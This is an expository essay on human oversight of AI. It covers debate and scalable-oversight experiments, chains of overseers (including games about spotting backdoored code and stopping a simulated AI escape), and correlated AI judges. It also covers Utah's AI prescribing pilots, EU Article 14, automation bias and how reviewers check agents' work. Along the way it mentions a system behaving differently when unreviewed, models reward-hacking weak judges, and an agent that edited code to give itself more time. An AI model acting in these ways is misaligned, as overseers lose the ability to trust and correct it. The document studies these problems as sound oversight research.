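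In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) uses this weakness of proofs to argue that countries need to keep people who understand mathematics. Park distinguishes a proof, a product that machines can make, from understanding, a capacity that people acquire over years of training. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form others could use. Earlier, researchers were able to work out how a small neural network did clock arithmetic because they recognised the mathematics it used, which converts addition into rotation around a circle.

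Fewer people are getting this training in the United States. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and that Harvard cut its intake by more than half. Park wants public institutions to evaluate advanced AI with their own access to the models. Park would also require AI systems that do consequential reasoning to put the claims a decision depends on into a form that a machine can check.

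AI can evidently do much of the work of translating mathematics into Lean, so part of Park's argument is already out of date. Park claims that formal checking uses up human expertise because people have to translate centuries of mathematics line by line, and cites two attempts to formalise the Erdős result. One filled the gaps with placeholders that proved nothing, and the other assumed two deep theorems without proof. But according to a post on skybrian-links, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalisation, without such assumptions, by 26 June 2026.

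People who can judge a statement are still needed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Park doesn't establish how many experts a country needs, and it may be far fewer than when people wrote all the proofs. But if the number falls too low, the country can't train replacements quickly.

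### Judging by track record

Most decisions don't come with a proof that an overseer can check, but the overseer can look at how the system's earlier decisions turned out, as an employer does with a new employee.

The US state of Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of products that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the review has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions after they are made. After that, they check a weekly sample.

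The state's contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and makes clear that the state does not endorse the product. It bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. It also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, to receive data for statistical validation, so officials don't have to rely entirely on the company's account of its record.

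Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%. For 100 cases the limit is 2.95%, since a system with that error rate would make no mistakes in 100 cases only one time in twenty. For 500 cases it is 0.60%. The limit is approximately 3/n. If the physicians found one error in the 500 cases, it would rise to just under 1%.

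An error rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 mistakes among a million patients. That may be tolerable for acne creams, especially as physicians make mistakes too. But the same record provides hardly any evidence about rare disasters. If the system did something dangerous once in 10,000 cases, there would be a 95% chance of not seeing it in the first 500. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a dangerous one.

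These figures also assume that the physicians recognise every error. If they catch only half, 500 cases with no apparent errors put the limit at 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Some harm may not have appeared by the time of the review. The figures also assume that future patients will resemble the first ones. If the first 500 are mostly healthy young adults, their results are weak evidence about pregnant patients. A software update may make the old record irrelevant. A system that could tell which cases physicians would review might also behave differently in the rest.

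Averages can also hide gaps in the evidence. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. If they found no errors among all 1,250, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.24%, lower than Nolla's. But the system can renew nearly 200 medicines. If patients were spread evenly, each medicine would have about six, and six cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. A fault that affected only one medicine could easily go unnoticed.

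Approval in advance also protects the patient whose prescription is under review, because a physician can reject it before it goes out. Later checks mainly protect future patients, by showing that the system needs fixing, since a physician who checks 5% of a week's prescriptions has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular bad one. Draft legislation that Utah published in November 2026 makes a similar distinction. "Meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), so neither sampling nor later review would count. Systems that prescribe without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's.

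### Budgets and prison sentences

Acne treatment suits this kind of checking because it has an agreed specification (physicians broadly agree on what counts as a bad prescription), observable results (most problems show up on the skin within weeks) and reversible errors (the patient can usually stop using the cream). Reversibility matters because a track record consists of real cases, and some will go wrong while overseers are still learning whether to trust the system. Checking a mathematical proof requires only an agreed specification, since a failed proof harms nobody if the checker rejects it before anyone uses it.

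Some public decisions meet these conditions fairly well. A council can set a maximum journey time for school buses, measure the journeys and change the routes the following week. A benefits office that calculates payments under settled rules can recheck a sample and pay any shortfall. But a family that missed its rent in the meantime may already have lost its home.

A national budget meets these conditions only in part. Officials can check that the figures add up and that no household loses money by working more. But there is no agreed specification of a good budget, because parties disagree about how much inequality to accept in exchange for growth. The results take years to arrive, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different budget. Parliament can restore a hospital's funding the year after cutting it, but the nurses may have found other jobs by then.

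Criminal sentencing is harder to check this way. A judge may want to punish, deter, protect the public and help the offender reform, and the law rarely fixes how much weight each aim should get. Even if everyone agreed to count only reoffending, the record would be incomplete. Suppose an AI system recommends prison for 40 offenders and probation for 60, the court follows its advice, and six of those on probation reoffend. The court knows about those six mistakes but can't observe how many of the 40 would not have reoffended on probation, so the true number of mistakes could be anywhere from 6 to 46. Researchers can narrow that range where courts assign similar cases at random to lenient and severe judges, but they still can't identify which prisoners should have been free.

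By this measure, a system that recommended prison for everyone would have a perfect record, because nobody would be on probation to reoffend. If a mistake were discovered, an appeal court could release the prisoner and award compensation, but it couldn't give back the years already served.

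## Overseers and citizens assisted by other AI systems

Many people respond to worries about cognitive asymmetry by arguing that an AI system should be compared with a person who has AI help, not with a person working alone. For example, a judge who can't check a sentencing recommendation against results could ask another AI system to look for faults in it. That system could read the whole case file in seconds and point the judge to the few pages that matter.

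The reply holds for some tools, such as the proof checker Lean, whose kernel experts can inspect. But an AI assistant may be as hard to judge as the system it helps to oversee.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker judge, often with AI help, reliably supervise a stronger system. A leading method is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because only one system can win, each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Once a system has learned to win debates, it can answer questions without holding one.

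The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Imagine an AI system that declares a flood barrier safe on the basis of a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The judge has no time to check them all. The opposing system disputes the final figure, so the two compare their figures at the halfway point. If those match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each further exchange halves the disputed stretch, and since

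1,024 / 2¹⁰ = 1

ten exchanges leave a single step for the judge to check. The dishonest side has to defend the whole calculation, while the honest side needs to find only one fault.

Debate between AI systems works only if the honest side can find the fault in its opponent's argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme could require an exponentially growing number of steps from the honest debater. They designed versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. Such proofs still assume that the judge gets the last small check right and that the question has a true answer. Two systems could disagree indefinitely about how much weight a criminal sentence should give to deterrence without either of them lying.

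### How people judge debates

In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of "consultancies", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that many judges went wrong by ending the debate too soon. Hidden texts favour debate, though, because the debaters can win by quoting the right passage, whereas an overseer often has all the documents but can't make sense of them.

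Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people who already had firm views to judge claims about COVID-19. About half of these judges doubted the scientific consensus. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who began with the right answer, only 39.5% still had it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

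*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate, with 507 people. The debaters had no material that was hidden from the judges. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

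That is a real improvement, but a coin toss would score 50%, and 57.6% is too low to justify approving a flood barrier. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no improvement.

Skilled rhetoric can undo some of this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be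 less slanted. But a system trained over millions of rounds to win debates would presumably find tricks like these on its own.

### One adviser and one overseer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This arrangement, called consultancy, did worse than debate in all these experiments, although a real assistant isn't told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as the consultants in the experiments were.

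Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a more realistic version. They told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and gave each of them four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of its answers.

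The totals hide what the people contributed. The model was wrong in 192 cases and right in 576. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the cases where it was wrong. Since 71% of all 768 answers is about 545, they must have been right in about 473 of the other cases, and

576 − 473 = 103

so they corrected 72 errors and introduced about 103 new ones. Even the 72 flatter them a little, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

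Showing people the model's arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. That improvement matters more for oversight than the average does, because an overseer's job is to catch errors. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People who already believe an answer tend to find support for it when they look for evidence.

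Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful study of people working with AI. Part of the success it reported seems to have come from participants who had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The models in both studies are now old. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people would have fewer to catch and more reason to stop looking.

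### Using AI systems as judges

People can't judge the millions of answers that a model produces in training, so developers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. The stronger model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems in this way. With the judge alone, the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on checked answers. The critic therefore closed

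(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap that the weak judge had caused. But when the researchers set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. They expect debaters to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

A critic also has to know more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit. An office could copy this cheaply by having one system propose, another criticise and a person decide, as long as the person checks the criticism.

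In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers cooperate instead of competing, narrowing their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This avoids rewarding rhetoric, but it does not protect the judge if both advisers make the same mistake.

### Chains of overseers

A chain of overseers might be able to supervise stronger AI systems than a single overseer could. A person would oversee a slightly stronger AI system, which would oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer faced a player that tried to defeat its oversight. They used the results to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

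They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, this is one half. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, it is 1/(1 + 10), or one chance in eleven.

A model's rating in a game differs from its rating for general ability, which the researchers took from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They modelled the game rating as flat below some minimum of general ability, rising in a straight line above that, and flat again beyond some maximum. Toddlers of every ability lose at chess, for example, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. If the sloped part rises by half a point per point of general ability for both sides, and equally able players are evenly matched, a gap of 400 points in general ability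 becomes a gap of 200 in the game. The weaker side then wins about 24% of the time, instead of the 9% it would win with a 400-point gap in the game.

The table gives the estimated success of the best chain for each game when the system at the top is 400 points above the original overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
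| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% win rate is far higher than the other rates, but it is barely better than no oversight, because a judge guessing at random would win half the time.

Every overseer in a chain has to succeed, so a chain helps when the task already favours the overseers but can do worse than a single overseer when it doesn't. Suppose that equally able players are evenly matched and that a player's rating in the oversight game rises one point for each point of general ability. A single overseer facing a gap of 400 points wins 9.1% of the time. Four overseers who each face a gap of 100 each win 36% of the time, but all four win only 0.36⁴, or 1.7%, of the time. Now suppose that spotting trouble is easier than hiding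 it, which gives overseers a head start of 400 points. A single overseer facing the same gap of 400 then wins 50% of the time. Two overseers who each face a gap of 200 each win 76% of the time, and both win 58% of the time.

Developers would also have to succeed with each new generation of AI. If oversight of each generation had a 90% chance of success, the chance that it succeeded every time would fall below one half by the seventh generation (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

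These figures come from simplified games between models that are now well behind the best, and the researchers had to instruct the models to act as opponents. The results for Debate are more encouraging, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained hardly any advantage over the judges. Designing tasks like Debate seems more promising than adding overseers to a chain.

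### Ashby's law and what it takes to amplify an overseer

In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a general limit in cybernetics, the law of requisite variety. It holds that a regulator can keep something within bounds only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets. If an AI agent's work can go wrong in twelve ways that each need a different correction, an overseer who knows three corrections will leave at least nine uncorrected.

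The law has an exception when stopping the system is always safe, because a stop button can then handle any number of faults with a single response. When stopping also does harm, as it would for a system that runs a hospital's drug supply, the overseer needs a variety of responses.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn the law into a condition for companies that run many AI agents:

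human variety × gain ≥ agents' variety

Gain is the factor by which tools multiply the range of problems overseers can handle. Software that sorts alerts, summarises them and passes on only the exceptions can raise it. Restricting the agents' tools instead reduces the range of problems the agents can produce. If a team can deal with 20 kinds of problem and its agents can produce 600, the gain has to be at least 30, even on the worst day. It also has to keep growing as the company adds agents, because the number of ways agents can interact grows faster than the number of agents.

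There is no agreed way to count the variety of a real office or of the people in it, so Telukunta and colleagues go too far in concluding that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically". But the inequality does show a limit on amplification. A tool that groups 30 kinds of problem under one heading helps if all 30 need the same response. If they need different responses, the tool has to tell them apart. The software then does most of the overseeing, and the person sets its aim.

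### Who oversees the AI overseer?

An AI system that assists overseers or citizens also needs an overseer. Using a third AI system for this doesn't solve the problem, because the third system needs an overseer too. Recchia and colleagues describe a related "dependency trap", in which people want AI for areas where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need expert judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

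The regress of AI systems checking other AI systems can end at something people can check themselves, such as the kernel that verifies proofs in Lean. Overseers can also test an AI checker with planted faults. They might slip 20 flawed reports into a batch of 200 and count how many of the 20 the checker flags. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to follow the checker's reasoning, but it covers only faults that people know how to plant.

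Using several AI checkers is another possibility. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same fault only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of the time. If they share the same blind spots, they still miss 10%, and the extra two are a waste of money.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure extends an older one that allows for chance. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the real figure is 94%, their excess agreement is

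(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

Later results are similar. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 82 of 83 cases where one model had been confidently wrong, the median verdict of three other language models repeated the wrong answer. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, as the answer keys were in several physics tests. That possibility makes the overseer's job harder, because when every model disagrees with the human expert,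 the overseer has to work out which side is mistaken.

Mixing models helps somewhat. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A regulator that wants independent checks should therefore ask which models its tools are built on, because products from different suppliers may use the same one.

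### AI for citizens

Citizens have far less time for oversight than officials do, so AI help could make a larger difference to them. Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press, which made information cheap. AI could also find the information, analyse it and help people understand it. Hall, a political economist, proposes three layers:

- **Information:** AI that helps voters and officials understand issues and their trade-offs.
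- **Representation:** a personal AI delegate that follows politics for each citizen. It could watch council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its user, claim unpaid benefits, file comments on new rules and suggest how to vote.
- **Governance:** rules that limit the power of the companies that own the AI.

AI delegates address a weakness in the chain of delegation. Representatives can neglect voters' wishes partly because hardly anyone has time to watch them. An AI delegate does not tire, so it could watch them all year.

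Hall describes several problems with current systems. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read much of the party's website but little from newspapers or other parties. AI advice on shareholder votes often matched that of professional advisers, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse it. Agents' stated values also drifted as they worked. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done.

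The hardest of these problems is that companies own the models that delegates run on. A citizen might ask a delegate to file a complaint against the company that built its model, and that company can change the model at any time. Hall wants something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would make violations detectable. He suggests starting where mistakes do little harm, such as school boards and shareholder votes.

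Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, propose welcoming uses of AI in a democracy that spread power rather than concentrate it. They accept that individual judges may choose AI tools to help interpret the law, but worry about one company's product becoming standard throughout the courts. A legislator who uses AI to turn her own principles into a bill depends less on lobbyists, but she gives up her power if her office uses it to write up whatever the party leadership wants.

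The number of users is a poor measure of how widely power has spread, because a million citizens with an AI delegate each may all depend on one model. Suppose 1,001 people vote between two options, one of which is better, and each has a 55% chance of choosing it. If their mistakes are independent, the majority chooses the better option about 99.9% of the time. If they all follow the same assistant, and it is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. Whoever controls that assistant could also decide the vote.

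A more basic objection is that citizens would be relying on AI systems they can't judge to judge other AI systems they can't judge. They already rely on parties, newspapers and unions, whose claims they rarely check, and they manage because they know roughly what each of these wants. Lupia and McCubbins argued similarly that legislators can learn from a biased witness if they know the bias. Citizens know less about what shapes an AI delegate's advice, and the delegate's owner can alter it overnight without telling them.

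Citizens could ask two delegates from rival companies to debate a proposal. The experiments with human judges suggest that this would serve them better than one adviser, at least on questions of fact. Citizens can also judge a delegate by its results when they can see them. Someone whose delegate claims a housing benefit will see whether the money arrives, but can't test the delegate's advice on a pension reform this way. The delegate's good record with benefit claims gives them little basis for deciding whether to follow that advice.

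## What human reviewers manage in practice

Even when AI tools help with checking, a person usually has to approve the result. Laws that require human oversight assume that this person can understand the system, notice its mistakes and overrule it. Evidence from job centres, hospitals and a biology laboratory suggests that reviewers often can't, although radiologists and AI worked well together in a large Swedish trial.

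### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems intended for eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to:

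- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a safe halt.

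Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds them in or specifies what the organisation using the system should do. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match can do great harm there.

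None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly.

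The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 of the Act will still require them to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

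Many AI agents will fall outside these rules because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent that runs an office vending machine, for example, would not count as high-risk. They also consider the oversight duties ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

Article 14 mainly governs what providers enable reviewers to do. It requires oversight to be effective but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A provider could supply good instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button for a system whose reviewers never catch an error.

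### Reviewers who rarely overrule

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases in which oversight was mostly nominal in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one case, Polish job centres used a program from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

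In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, so many processed them without a proper review.

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This limits how many of the system's mistakes they could have caught. If the system was wrong in 10% of cases, officers who overruled it in 5% missed at least half of its mistakes. The 95% figure doesn't prove that officers trusted the system too much, since that level of trust would be justified if the system was right 95% of the time.

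Reviewers also defer when nobody puts pressure on them. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it wasn't. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions similar results from flight simulators, where pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to spot the problem.

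Explanations can make this worse. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with recommendations from a machine learning system. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Some reviewers may not share lawmakers' aims. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

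Ben Green had already reviewed evidence of this kind, along with 41 oversight policies, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some of the policies restricted decisions made by a computer alone, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also found that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because a promise of human review reassures the public without fixing the flaws.

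The COMPAS risk score, whose formula was a trade secret, is an example of this second problem. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using it, relying on their discretion to disregard the score and requiring a written warning about its limitations, but neither safeguard made the score more accurate.

If Green is right, a requirement for human oversight can be worse than useless, because it may lead a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. His survey can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what those governments would have done without the requirement.

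### One fly for the whole group

The reviewers in these cases judged a single score or recommendation. Someone who reviews an AI agent may also have to judge how it reached its result. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists tested agents on ordinary research tasks.

For one task, the laboratory had data from an experiment that filmed fruit flies while an LED turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averages those figures across the group.

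The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the testers' margin of error, and the file would have passed if they had checked only the output. When they reviewed the agent's work, they found that it had picked one fly to represent the whole group and in effect copied that fly's data for all the others. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the numbers were right only because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

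Suppose that five flies speed up by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is

(1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 7) / 5 = 4

An agent that picks the third fly also reports 4, while one that picks the first reports 1. A reviewer who sees only the 4 can't tell whether it came from a sound method or a lucky choice. Five copies of one fly would also make the light's effect look perfectly consistent, when it varied by a factor of seven.

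Unlike most overseers, the testers knew the right answer and the right method, and they were looking for failures. One laboratory's results can't show how common such shortcuts are, but an official who checks only whether an agent's totals look plausible could easily miss one.

Reviewing an agent's work also takes time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading at average speed. Asking the agent to explain its work is quicker but unreliable, because a coherent explanation can still be incomplete or false.

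### Approving an agent's plan

Many agents ask for permission as they work, because reviewing a log afterwards may be too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on how this affects users. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call "approval fatigue". This is understandable, because proper checks can take up most of the working day. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each check takes two minutes, checking every request takes six hours and forty minutes.

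Experienced software developers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. They treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Both shortcuts are sensible, but an agent can depart from its plan. The agent that Sakana AI tested could have presented a good plan for an experiment before it edited the code to give itself more time.

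The person who approves the steps is often the one who wants the job finished, so refusing permission delays their own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval.

The paper also describes how poor review could make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent has done well. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could teach agents to write such summaries whether or not the work is sound. This is plausible, but the paper presents no new data showing that it has happened.

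People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people a document to judge, while an agent acts, so someone has to follow a whole sequence of steps as it unfolds. Many of the adaptations recorded so far are shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a job because a machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator can't follow every step in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

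The operator also has to take over when the machine fails. Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. Operators get worse at these tasks because they rarely practise them. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Reviewers also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive.

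In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

This supports the World Economic Forum article's argument that better AI can weaken oversight, but fewer errors may still get through. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 decisions and miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. They let 35 errors through if half the decisions are wrong, but only three if 1% are wrong. The better system is safer unless its remaining errors are much more serious.

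### Two medical studies

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, they introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

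Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other explanations are possible because the study only compared two periods. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period, when the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

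A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a much more encouraging result. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, the software rated each scan's risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

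In one trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

Both studies can be right, because the Polish one measured what doctors could do without AI after they had started using it, and the Swedish one measured what doctors and AI achieved together. Swedish radiologists could be losing some of their unaided skill even as they find more cancers with AI.

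The Swedish trial also didn't test how well radiologists correct the AI's mistakes. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, the AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than a good screening system's would be, and the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply. The Swedish results may therefore owe more to the quality of the software than to the radiologists' ability to catch its mistakes.

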